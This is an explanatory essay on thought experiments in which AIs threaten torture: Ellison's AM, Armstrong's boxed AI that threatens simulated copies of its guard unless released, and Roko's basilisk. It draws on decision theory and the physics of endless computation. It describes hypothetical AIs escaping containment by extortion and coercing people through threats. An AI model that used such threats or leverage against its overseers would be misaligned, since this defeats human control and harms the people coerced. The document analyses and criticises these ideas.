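# Eternal torture as a threat in thought experiments about AI

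## What are these thought experiments about?

In several thought experiments about artificial intelligence (AI), a very powerful machine threatens people, or copies of them, with extreme and perhaps endless suffering. People have argued about these scenarios mostly on internet forums, especially LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The arguments draw on decision theory, ethics and the philosophy of mind.

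The image appeared in fiction before it appeared in these thought experiments. In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a military computer called AM becomes conscious, kills almost all of humanity and keeps five people alive underground to torment them. After the narrator, Ted, helps the other four to die, AM turns him into a jelly-like creature that cannot kill itself and continues to torment him.

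Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, posted a different scenario to LessWrong in 2010. A man called Dave guards a boxed AI, which can only compute and exchange text with him. The AI threatens to create several million conscious copies of Dave and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. It then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

Roko's basilisk dates from July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future benevolent AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did too little to bring it about. It is named after a legendary reptile whose glance kills, because the argument implies that merely hearing the idea puts a person in danger.

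The machines in these stories have different reasons for hurting people, and AM's is hatred. EBSCO's *I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream*, a reference entry on Ellison's book, puts the torture at 109 years. During that time, AM has no demand that its captives could meet. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes AM telling them that if the word "hate" were engraved on every tiny fraction of its 387.44 million miles of circuits, it would not equal a billionth of what AM feels.

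Suppose the people in each story did everything the machine could ask of them. AM would go on torturing them. Armstrong's AI would be free and have no further use for the copies. Roko's AI would have nobody to punish, because everyone had helped. Armstrong's AI and Roko's use suffering as an incentive, so the best outcome for each is that the threat works and nobody gets hurt. It therefore makes sense to ask whether making the threat would benefit them, but that question doesn't apply to AM.

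Roko's scenario is stranger than Armstrong's, in which an existing AI threatens Dave directly. Roko's AI does not exist yet, so its targets have to work out the threat for themselves. It would also punish people for things they had already failed to do, which looks a lot like revenge.

### Superintelligence, singletons and copies

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every kind of thinking. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about such an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. But intelligence alone would not make an AI's threat of long torture credible, because somebody might stop the AI.

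Singletons matter in these thought experiments because a punishment lasting millions of years is hardly conceivable except under a stable one. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government could qualify, but in these thought experiments the singleton is a superintelligent AI with no rival able to check it. Bostrom thought that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a bad one would be worse than a bad state because it would have no neighbours to invade or outcompete it and its people would have nowhere to emigrate. He also thought a singleton might be perpetually stable once it had formed.

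AM fits the description because it absorbed the Russian and Chinese war computers. Armstrong's AI does not, since Dave can switch it off, and it makes its threat because it is weak.

A simulated copy is a computer-run reconstruction of a person's mind, which these scenarios assume to be conscious. The assumption rests on substrate independence, the view that experience depends on the pattern of processing and that silicon could carry this pattern as well as neurons do. According to Scientific American, many neuroscientists doubt that the qualities that make consciousness possible are unique to biological tissue. Some philosophers, including John Searle, have denied that running a program could ever be enough for a mind. If Searle is right, the millions of programs that Armstrong's AI can produce would not suffer, even though they behave like Dave in agony.

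### What a benevolent AI would want

Roko called the future AI benevolent in a sense that goes back to Yudkowsky's (2004) proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The proposal starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is would not help him much by silently handing him box A.

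Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone. An AI should pursue what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and it should act where those improved wishes agree. The strength and clarity of people's preferences count as well as their numbers, so a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to impose it.

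The extrapolation covers character as well as knowledge. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred grew morally, he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

An AI built this way would presumably never resemble AM, because the extrapolation removes motives like hatred. Roko suggested that it might still punish people to bring about a good future sooner.

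### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take an act with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of changing nothing:

(0.01 × −$1,000) + (0.99 × $0) = −$10

Someone who takes a 1% risk of losing $1,000 loses either $1,000 or nothing. But someone who took the same risk thousands of times would lose about $10 each time on average, so a person who goes by expected value would pay up to $10 to avoid taking it once.

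The same sum works for pain, provided that pain fits on a scale with everything else. The disvalue of an outcome is how bad it is, measured on the same scale as the value of good outcomes. Say that giving in to a threat costs *c*, that the threatened harm has disvalue *D*, and that giving in lowers the probability of the harm by *p*. Then giving in has the higher expected value whenever

*p* × *D* > *c*

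If *p* is one in a million, a threatened harm a million times as bad as obeying makes the two options equally bad in expectation, and any worse harm favours obedience. These arguments therefore depend heavily on the severity of the torture, because somebody who has no evidence that would raise *p* can still describe a larger *D*. Whether anyone should follow the arithmetic that far is one of the main disputes about the subject.

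The quantity *c* is easy to forget, but it is enormous for Dave because it includes whatever an AI willing to torture millions of copies of him would do once free.

### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of decision theory

The formula leaves open whether an act must cause a drop in probability to count as lowering it. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. This version comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the player would take only B. She has already made her prediction and left.

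| | She predicted "only B" | She predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory is the view that one should judge an act only by what it causes. Nothing the player does now can change what is in B, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. A player who accepts the theory therefore takes both. The predictor nearly always foresees this, so the player typically gets $1,000.

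Logical decision theory is a family of views (the main versions are called timeless, updateless and functional) on which one chooses as if settling what every accurate prediction of one's choice will say. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor's model of the player to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, a working calculator elsewhere will show 7,336 too. A player who thinks this way does not treat the prediction as fixed while the choice varies. The expected values are then:

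- only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both: (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $1,001,000) = $11,000

So the player takes only B and usually leaves with the million.

None of this requires the future to cause the past, but correlation alone is not enough. Suppose that smoking were harmless, and that a lesion made people both enjoy smoking and develop cancer. Refraining would then be evidence that a person lacked the lesion, but it would not reduce their risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares would smoke in that case because the lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model anyone's reasoning.

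Defenders of causal decision theory answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. A game could also pay whoever picks the alphabetically first option, but that would not make choosing alphabetically wise. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to which boxes she expects players to take, however they reach their decisions. They also point out that a causal reasoner, if given the chance before the prediction, would make a precommitment, a binding promise in advance, to take only B. This is awkward for anyone who calls taking only B foolish, though a causal theorist can reply that a promise made before the prediction causes the million to be there, while a choice made afterwards does not. Philosophers still disagree about the problem.

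The puzzle can also arise without an uncanny predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people in separate rooms who reason in exactly the same way. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Two causal reasoners defect and get $1,000 each, while two logical reasoners cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, because each knows that the other will reach the same decision. A person and an exact simulated copy would be in much the same position.

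The difficulty with Roko's basilisk is timing. By the time the AI exists, people in the past have either helped or not, and punishing them cannot change that. An AI that judged acts only by their effects would have no reason to punish anyone to get that help. An AI that followed a logical decision theory might see itself as the player in Newcomb's problem, with the people of the past as the predictors, and consider what it would be best for them to have predicted. There are good reasons to doubt that people today could predict a superintelligence well enough to be those predictors.

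### Four questions that retellings run together

Popular accounts tend to reduce these scenarios to one frightening sentence. BetaNews' *AI to humanity* (2015) summarizes the boxed AI's message as "open the box or suffer endlessly". Armstrong's AI threatened each of three million copies with a thousand years of torture. The total of three billion years is appalling but finite, and no single copy endures more than a thousand. How bad the suffering is depends on its intensity, its duration and how many suffer, so calling it endless changes the threat a great deal.

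Making the threatened torture worse does not make it more likely to happen. BetaNews assumes that the AI "has already convinced us of its premise" and then asks what stops us from opening the box, which skips most of the interesting doubts. Somebody would have to build such an AI, and it would have to be able to make conscious copies, choose to make the threat, and carry it out. As an illustration, if each of those four steps had a one-in-ten chance, assuming the steps before it, the chance of all four happening would be one in 10,000.

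The thought experiments also differ in who suffers. AM torments the original five people in their own, much-altered bodies. Armstrong's AI would torture copies of Dave, and Dave would fear for himself only if he thought he might be one. Roko's AI might arrive after its targets had died, so in many versions of the basilisk it tortures simulated copies of them instead. Vice's *The Superintelligent AI Says You're Just a Daydream* suggests that when people meet a computer able to run many virtual universes, it may become more probable that they are its daydream. That probability could be high while the chance of torture was very low, or the reverse.

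Finally, the AIs differ in what they gain from torture. AM gets whatever satisfaction hatred brings. Armstrong's AI gains its freedom if Dave gives in, but it is hard to see what it would gain from carrying out the torture once he has refused. Roko's AI could gain by being built sooner, but only if people foresaw the punishment and acted on it. Some retellings give Roko's AI a grudge against those who failed to help, which more or less turns it into AM. This hides the weakest point in the argument, which is that an AI using torture as an incentive has to gain something from it, because an AI with a grudge needs no further reason to torture anyone.

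## Why did the original basilisk argument need so severe a punishment?

The threat from Roko's AI was meant to make people give more money, which would have improved the AI's chance of existing. Roko thought that people were giving far too little, and he had explained why in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden* on 22 July 2010, the day before he posted the basilisk.

### The shortage of donors

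Roko argued that markets pay people for being useful to strangers, and that charity has nothing comparable. Suppose a woman gives most of her income to a charity that helps billions of people by a tiny amount each. The billions don't notice, but her partner, children and friends lose a great deal and do. Economists who study politics see a similar imbalance when an industry lobbies hard for a subsidy that costs each taxpayer a few cents. Roko expected the people around a donor to retaliate. Friends would think her weird, and potential partners would choose someone else.

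Roko was thinking especially of people who gave to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. On LessWrong, the obvious recipient was Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Roko thought the socially optimal gift was almost everything a person had, and he knew of nobody who had given 99.5% of their disposable income to any charity.

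Roko's evidence was thin. He mentioned an important person in the movement whose partner wanted them to do less, his own troubles with family and friends, and some psychology experiments, including one in which thoughts of romance made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries but not on necessities. He considered the experiments only weak evidence. One commenter answered that people resent anything that takes a partner's attention away, charitable or not, and that donors are free to find friends who approve of them. But more approving friends would not have closed the gap Roko cared about, between the amount that is best for the donor to give and the amount that is best for everyone.

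Another commenter doubted that a lack of money was holding the research back, since mathematical breakthroughs don't depend on money. This objection is a bigger problem for the basilisk, because an AI would have no reason to extort money that could not speed up its creation.

### The threat

The billions of people whom a donor helps cannot reward her for giving or punish her for keeping her money. A superintelligence acting on behalf of all of them could do either. In his post of 23 July, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", Roko worried that it would choose punishment. His reasoning went roughly like this:

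1. Work on existential risk is short of money, and more money would make a good outcome from superintelligence more likely.
2. If the outcome is good, the world may end up with a singleton that carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).
3. So much depends on that outcome that the singleton would approve of almost anything that had made it more likely.
4. People in 2010 can guess how the singleton will treat them. If they expect it to punish donors who held back, they will give more.
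5. The singleton may therefore have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income.

The idea may not have started with Roko. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, Roko was an intern at SIAI, where people were already discussing something like it.

The claim that an AI which does not exist yet "may have precommitted" to something refers to the way its code is written. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, explains this with two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob is a program that nobody has run yet, and Alice has read his code. Once run, he will give Alice things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. If Alice is sure that Bob will exist one day, she therefore has a reason to leave him the money. If Bob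 were a causal reasoner, Alice would see from his code that he would not bother to punish her once her decision was in the past, and she could keep her money.

Roko's readers were in a much weaker position than Alice because they had no code to read. Yudkowsky has objected that nobody on Earth knows enough to do what Alice does.

The threat can only influence people who foresee it, so it falls on those who knew about existential risks. Roko thought it would fall hardest on people who had considered the argument itself, because they had the best chance of predicting the AI. Everyone who had ignored the whole problem would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", while the same world would be "a living hell" for many of the people who had given money. Roko guessed that the less generous half of these donors might suffer this fate. Under a strict reading of the 100% rule, nearly all of them would,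 because he had never heard of anyone who gave 99.5%.

Roko called this arrangement unjust, though "oh-so-very utilitarian". He also noticed that it reinforced itself. A donor who gives more out of fear shows that the threat works on her, which makes the AI more likely to punish people like her. He added that even a donor who put the probability of punishment at only 1% was worse off than someone who dismissed existential risk as nonsense, because the AI had essentially no reason to punish that person.

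### Why punish donors instead of rewarding them?

In a footnote, Roko explained why a benevolent AI might punish donors who held back instead of rewarding its supporters. If the world after the AI's arrival is already optimal, he argued, the AI can't improve it further for donors. It could make them better off than everyone else only by making everyone else worse off, which would harm billions of people. Punishing the donors who held back might do very little harm overall, because there are so few of them.

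RationalWiki adds a figure that makes the harm of the punishment look even smaller relative to its benefit. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could prevent those deaths would save that many lives by arriving a day sooner. In the passage that later writers usually quote, Roko says that the threat would make a good outcome more likely, not that it would make it happen sooner.

The footnote also helps to explain why the punishment had to be harsh. A reward motivates people only if it is better than what they would get for doing nothing, and in Roko's future, people who do nothing get paradise. Few would give up their whole income for a small chance of a slightly better paradise. The threat of punishment can be a stronger motive because the AI can make the drop from paradise to a living hell as large as it chooses.

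Honours also run into the problem that the footnote describes, even though a statue costs very little. People enjoy high status largely because others have less of it, and Roko had cited research in his earlier post that linked happiness to relative income. Raising the status of donors would therefore lower everyone else's.

The weak point in the footnote is the word "optimal". If nothing could make the world better, torturing some of the people in it would presumably make it worse. Roko accepted that punishment had a downside and said only that it might be small. Its size depends on how severe the punishment is, which in turn depends on how likely people think the threat is to be carried out.

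### How severe is severe enough?

Giving in to a threat has the higher expected value when *p* × *D* > *c*. For Roko's donor, *c* is the cost of handing over the rest of her disposable income, and *p* is the amount by which doing so lowers the probability of punishment. Dividing both sides by *p* gives the disvalue *D* that the punishment needs:

*D* > *c* / *p*

Suppose that giving up her entire disposable income for life would be as bad for a donor as one month of torture, and that every further month of torture is as bad as the first. Both assumptions are only for illustration. The threat then needs the following punishments:

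| Probability (*p*) | The punishment must be worse than | Length of torture needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, Roko's figure in the post | 100 × *c* | 8 years and 4 months |
| 1 in 500, Roko's later figure | 500 × *c* | about 42 years |
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000,000,000,000 × *c* | about 83 billion years |

The figure of 1 in 500 comes from a comment Roko wrote some months later, when he wished he had never come across any of these ideas. It was his estimate of the chance that he had harmed himself by thinking about them, which he called "not a very small" probability. RationalWiki preserves the comment.

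At either of Roko's own figures, the argument needs a terrible punishment but not an endless one. Forty-two years of torture is already horrific. Even at a probability of one in a trillion, 83 billion years would be enough, which is about six times the age of the universe. The punishment has to be endless only if the probability is negligible or nobody is willing to state it. For any particular probability above zero, some finite punishment is severe enough. But someone who wants the threat to work on everyone, including people who think it almost impossible, cannot name a finite punishment that is sure to be enough.

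The size of the demand matters as well as the probability. If Roko's AI had asked for 5% of people's disposable income, each person's sacrifice would have been at most a twentieth as large, and probably smaller, because people give up their least important spending first. A much milder punishment would then have been enough. The 100% rule also makes the threat less effective. A person who could bear to give 60% but not 100% gets the same punishment for giving 60% as for giving nothing, so the threat gives her no reason to give anything.

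The table makes an assumption favorable to the threat, that giving everything makes a donor completely safe. Roko's 1% was the probability that the AI would punish donors, and it equals *p* only under that assumption. If giving everything only halves a donor's risk, *p* is 0.5% and the punishment must be worse than 200 × *c*. By Roko's account, a donor who gives out of fear also makes the AI more likely to want to punish her. If this cancelled out the protection she gained by giving, *p* would be zero and no punishment, however horrible, would give her a reason to pay. If it outweighed that protection, harsher torture would give her a stronger reason to refuse.

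Greater severity also gives the AI more reason not to punish, if it really is benevolent and counts the suffering of the people it punishes. Suppose 1,000 donors hold back. At Roko's 1% probability, the sufficient punishment comes to about 8,300 years of torture in total. At one in a trillion, it comes to about 83 trillion years, or roughly 12,000 years for every person alive in 2010. Roko suggests in a footnote that punishing a few people might do relatively little harm, which is much easier to believe of the first total than the second. Endless torture frightens even people who think the threat very improbable, but it gives a benevolent AI far more reason not to carry out the threat. Some people would say that even the first total is too much suffering to justify, or that no benevolent AI would torture anyone, whatever the benefit.

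Roko's own solution was a trick to make obedience cheaper, which explains the strange title of his post. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one branch. According to RationalWiki, a donor buys a ticket and precommits to giving all her winnings to AI research. This is supposed to count as keeping her side of the bargain in every branch. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was doing this himself, he answered "sure".

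If the trick worked, *c* would fall from a lifetime's disposable income to the price of a lottery ticket. With a 1% chance of punishment, a two-dollar ticket would be worth buying if the punishment were worse than losing $200, so the AI could threaten a fine instead of a living hell. But lotteries pay out less than they take in, so the AI would receive, averaged over all the branches, less than two dollars per ticket. It is hard to see why an AI that demanded 100% of people's disposable income would settle for that.

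### What Roko wanted people to conclude

Roko concluded that nobody should ever build an AI like the basilisk, because it would torture people who failed to donate, as Rob Bensinger (2015) pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. Many retellings present nearly the opposite argument, treating the basilisk as a reason to help build the AI or as a way of getting people to pay for it.

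Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, quoted an exchange from the comments under Roko's post. Gerard, a commenter, said threats of torture would be a poor way to raise funds, since people would be more likely to storm SIAI with pitchforks than to send it money. Roko agreed, and wrote that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal under which its planned AI could not punish people trying to reduce existential risk.

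Bensinger explained the confusion as one between an argument and a conditional statement. Roko asserted that if people build this AI, it will punish donors who hold back. Someone who accepts this might decide to donate, but someone who finds such punishment intolerable could just as well treat it as a reason not to build the AI. Several websites reported that people had used the basilisk to ask for money, but Bensinger had seen no evidence that anyone ever had. He thought the mistake mattered because trying to extort money with a bad argument is a much more serious charge than owning a blog where somebody once posted one.

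Bensinger was right about Roko's conclusion, but Roko wrote the post both to object to CEV and to give practical advice to donors who feared the punishment, which is why he included the lottery trick. He clearly wanted people to give more money to reduce existential risk, but he opposed one particular design for the AI and the threat he thought it would make.

The two readings require very different amounts of suffering. If the basilisk is meant to make people obey, the punishment must be severe enough to outweigh the burden of obeying even after it is discounted for its low probability. An objection to CEV only has to show that the AI would do something its designers would find unacceptable. Ten years of torture for its own supporters would be enough for that, and one year probably would be too.

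### How "a living hell" became eternal torture

In the much-quoted passage from July 2010, Roko describes the AI's response with the words "punish" and "a living hell", without specifying how long the punishment would last. His contrast between the living hell and a world of fun and plenty may suggest that the two would last equally long, but people also use "a living hell" for temporary hardships, such as a bad year at work.

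Later writers on LessWrong used language at least as strong. RationalWiki quotes one of them, Mitchell Porter, writing of an AI that would send people to "transhuman hell". On 15 June 2014 a post about the basilisk on the community website MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), warned readers that they, or perfect future simulations of them, might now be in danger of "eternal torture". A month later David Auerbach brought the idea to a much larger audience in Slate, where the punishment was an eternity in a torture chamber. The endless version therefore predates the Slate article, though Slate probably did more than MetaFilter to spread it.

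Part of the explanation may be that few people could check what Roko had written. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned discussion of it on LessWrong for several years. During the ban, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki, RationalWiki was the main source of information about it. Even scholars had to rely on RationalWiki. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an academic article that considers these thought experiments as a kind of religion, lists Roko's post as "deleted by LessWrong" and cites RationalWiki's copy.

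The comparison in that article's title probably helped too. Pascal's wager is the 17th-century argument that one should believe in God, however doubtful his existence, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The version of the RationalWiki article that Bensinger criticized in 2015 opened by calling the basilisk a futurist version of the wager. A later version kept the comparison in its introduction. Further down, it quoted Roko's wish to replace CEV and said that part of his motivation was to point out a possible flaw in CEV, but a reader who stopped after the introduction would have seen the comparison and missed this motivation.

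Bensinger quoted a retelling on the website Outer Places that treats the argument as a wager. In it, Roko tells everyone to appease an all-powerful AI because, although they have "no idea" whether it will ever exist, defying it would be too terrible to risk. Roko had discussed a probability of 1%. When a retelling replaces this with "no idea", the argument has to rely entirely on the severity of the punishment, and eternal torture is the obvious threat.

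However, not every retelling made the punishment worse. In Business Insider's version, which Bensinger also quoted, the robots kill people who failed to help. The Alignment Forum's wiki mentions torture but does not specify its duration. In his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the journalist Tom Chivers has the basilisk threaten to torture a perfect copy of a person's mind for "billions of subjective years".

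West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces Chivers's version secondhand. The blogger then compares the basilisk to an all-powerful being who brings people back to life and punishes them "through all eternity", and says the two stories are the same. But a threat of a billion years, or 12 billion months, would be enough for the donor who would rather give up all her disposable income than suffer one month of torture, at any probability above one in 12 billion.

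## Could suffering be endless, and is longer suffering always worse?

"Eternal torture" can mean three things. The torture might literally never stop, it might last a vast but finite time, like the billions of years in Chivers's version, or it might end fairly soon and only feel endless to the victim. Human torturers can already make a prisoner feel that the torture will never end. Torture that never stopped would need a machine that ran for ever. Physicists have argued since the 1970s about whether anything like that is possible, though they were asking whether life could last for ever.

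### Finite memory

Suppose a simulated copy runs on a closed, deterministic machine, meaning that the machine receives no outside input and each of its states determines the next. With *n* bits of memory, the machine has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it keeps running, it must eventually return to a state it has already been in. A machine with 3 bits, for example, has eight possible states, so its ninth state must be a repeat. From then on, the machine goes through the same sequence of states forever. An endless simulation on such a machine must therefore eventually repeat the same experiences over and over.

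A machine with n bits of memory can run for a very long time before it repeats a state. With 437 bits, about as much as a short line of text takes up, it could go through a trillion trillion states per second for 10¹⁰⁰ years, or about 3 × 10¹³¹ states, without a repeat. But many of these states might differ only in ways the victim can't feel, such as the reading on an internal counter, so the victim's experiences could start repeating long before the machine did. Feeding in random numbers from outside would break up the loop, but the machine would still only revisit the same 2ⁿ states in a different order.

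### Finite energy

A victim with limited memory can keep having new experiences only if the machine erases old ones. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant of nature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A store of energy *E* therefore pays for at most

*E* / (*kT* ln 2)

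erasures, which is a finite number for any fixed temperature. But the number grows without limit as *T* falls towards zero, and an expanding universe keeps getting colder.

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson used this cooling to argue that life could last for ever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a creature rebuilt to run at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. It would use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. The creature would also have to hibernate for longer and longer periods, because at very low temperatures it could not get rid of its waste heat fast enough while awake.

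Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, set out the mathematics before attacking the conclusion. Let the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in proportion to *t*⁻ᵖ, where *t* is time. Then:

- total experience grows as ∫ *t*⁻²ᵖ d*t*, which is infinite if *p* ≤ 1/2
- total energy use grows as ∫ *t*⁻³ᵖ d*t*, which is finite if *p* > 1/3

Any *p* between these limits, such as 0.4, gives an infinite amount of experience for a finite amount of energy. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could live forever on roughly the energy the Sun radiates in eight hours.

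Krauss and Starkman think that this fails in our universe, and probably in any other. On the standard picture of cosmology, a constant energy in empty space makes the expansion accelerate. That energy also gives space a minimum temperature, so *T* can't keep falling, and it puts everything beyond about 18 billion light years, by their figures, permanently out of reach. They argue that even without this acceleration, a civilization could collect only a finite amount of energy. A hibernating creature would also need an alarm clock, which uses energy and would eventually break while everyone who could repair it was asleep.

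Krauss and Starkman allow one possible exception. A computer that never erases anything can in principle run on almost no energy if it runs slowly enough, but with finite memory it could only do "eternal reshuffling of the same data". They don't count this as life, though it might still count as torture if the data were a mind in pain. Even so, they expect random quantum events to break any finite machine eventually.

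Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, answered that both sides were right about different kinds of life. A digital system stores information in separate states with fixed gaps in energy between them, and it freezes once the temperature is far below those gaps. Dyson's alternative was a cloud of dust grains in space, which could spread out as it cooled and so have more and more states to use. This reply gives the threat little support, because a simulated copy in a computer is digital and so, on Dyson's account, could not last forever. To make the torture endless, an AI would have to move its victim into such a cloud, and even that might not be enough. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a later statement by Dyson to support the claim that his scheme fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

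It is less certain than it was that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) reports that some new data hint at a remote possibility that the universe will one day collapse in a "Big Crunch". If the energy of empty space faded away, there would no longer be a minimum temperature, but Krauss and Starkman's other objections would remain. *The Beginning and the End* quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the "omega-point" theory, in which even a collapsing universe allows an unlimited number of computational steps in a finite time.

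Literally endless torture therefore looks very doubtful, but the limits are no comfort to anyone worried about finite torture. Krauss and Starkman expect that energy supplies would let civilizations last more than 10⁵⁰ years. Torture lasting 10⁵⁰ years would be enough of a threat to Roko's donor at any probability above about one in 10⁵¹. The difference between 10⁵⁰ years and eternity matters mainly for arguments that treat the disvalue of the torture as infinite.

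### Does an exact repetition add anything?

Suppose an AI tortures a simulated copy for one year, resets the program to its starting point, and repeats exactly the same year a billion times. The copy never remembers an earlier round. Does this count as a billion years of suffering or as one year?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks the same question about two brains in identical conscious states. He defends the view he calls Duplication, that there are two experiences, against Unification, the view that both brains produce a single experience. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, so added pain could not be a reason to object to the copying. Bostrom also finds it far-fetched that torturing somebody could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere.

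The copy can exist at a different time from the original. Bostrom points out that, under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it happened to enter a state that had never occurred anywhere, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a sequence that had already occurred. If an AI repeated a round of torture exactly, the second round would then cause no pain, even though the victim would scream just as before.

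Unification has even odder consequences if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thought quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anybody did. Nobody could cause any pain, because the same pain would exist anyway, so even the AI's first round would be harmless. Unification would also undermine scientific measurement. Astronomers measure the background radiation of the universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers would get 3.1 degrees by mistake, which matters little if they are rare. But under Unification each possible experience exists only once, so mistaken readings would be as common as correct ones.

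A compromise might be to count each repetition for less than the one before. This doesn't help in an infinite universe, where infinitely many copies of the experience would already exist and another would add nothing.

Bostrom found only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In Zuboff's example, two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same inputs while someone swaps them piece by piece. If you are one of the brains, you end up on the other side of the table without crossing it at any particular moment. Zuboff concluded that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that there could be two separate streams of experience throughout, whatever we decide about which of them is yours.

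Many people have intuitions that support Zuboff's view, though. Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagined that everybody lives in a simulation running in 100 identical copies. The operators are almost out of money and can either shut down 99 copies or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Both options save one copy on average, but Dai would choose the first, because extra identical copies don't seem to add much. One commenter applied this to torture and thought that 50 copies of a tortured mind were no worse than one, since the other 49 were redundant information.

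Dai's example is weaker evidence about torture than it seems. Its second option carries a 99% chance that everybody dies, and someone could want to avoid that without having any view on the value of a second identical copy. A second copy of a happy life might also disappoint, as a second copy of the same book does, but this reasoning doesn't carry over to pain, which nobody values for its variety. Bostrom's view that the second round hurts as much as the first seems much more plausible. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) likewise hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one.

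Even if Unification were true, an AI could get around it by showing the victim a different number in each round of torture, because Unification applies only to experiences that are exactly the same. Nine digits would be enough to make a billion rounds all different. But a finite digital machine would eventually run out of different rounds, so the suffering on it could add up without limit only if exact repetitions count as additional suffering.

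Bostrom also argues that the quantity of an experience can be a fraction. If a computer's parts are so unreliable that it completes a program partly by luck, the run might amount to 0.85 of an experience, for example. The pain would feel just as intense, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. A torture machine that slowly wore out could therefore produce less and less pain without the victim noticing any relief.

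### Does an hour of pain count as a thousand years in a faster mind?

Armstrong's AI would have to run the copies of Dave at nearly nine million times human speed to fit the thousand subjective years it threatened into an hour. Hardware might allow speeds like this, since *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023) says that electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than neurons. Bostrom and Shulman believe that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a program that runs in half the time produces the same experience, in both quantity and quality. If they are right, an hour of pain in a mind running a thousand times faster than ours is as bad as a thousand hours of the same pain in ours.

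Mogensen, a philosopher, disagrees with this view but explains well why people find it attractive. In his thought experiment, somebody records everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman, Simone, throughout her life. After her death, computers use the recording to simulate her life several times. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but the computations are identical and each life feels the same from the inside. Intuitively, none of these lives contains more pain than the others. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* offers a principle that supports this intuition: if you could not tell from the inside which of two versions of your brain you were, both deserve equal moral weight.

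Mogensen's challenge is to say what felt duration is. It has to be a feature of the experience itself, not just a belief about how much time has passed, because a person who has six minutes of pain and thinks it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. Mogensen considers two theories about what that feature is.

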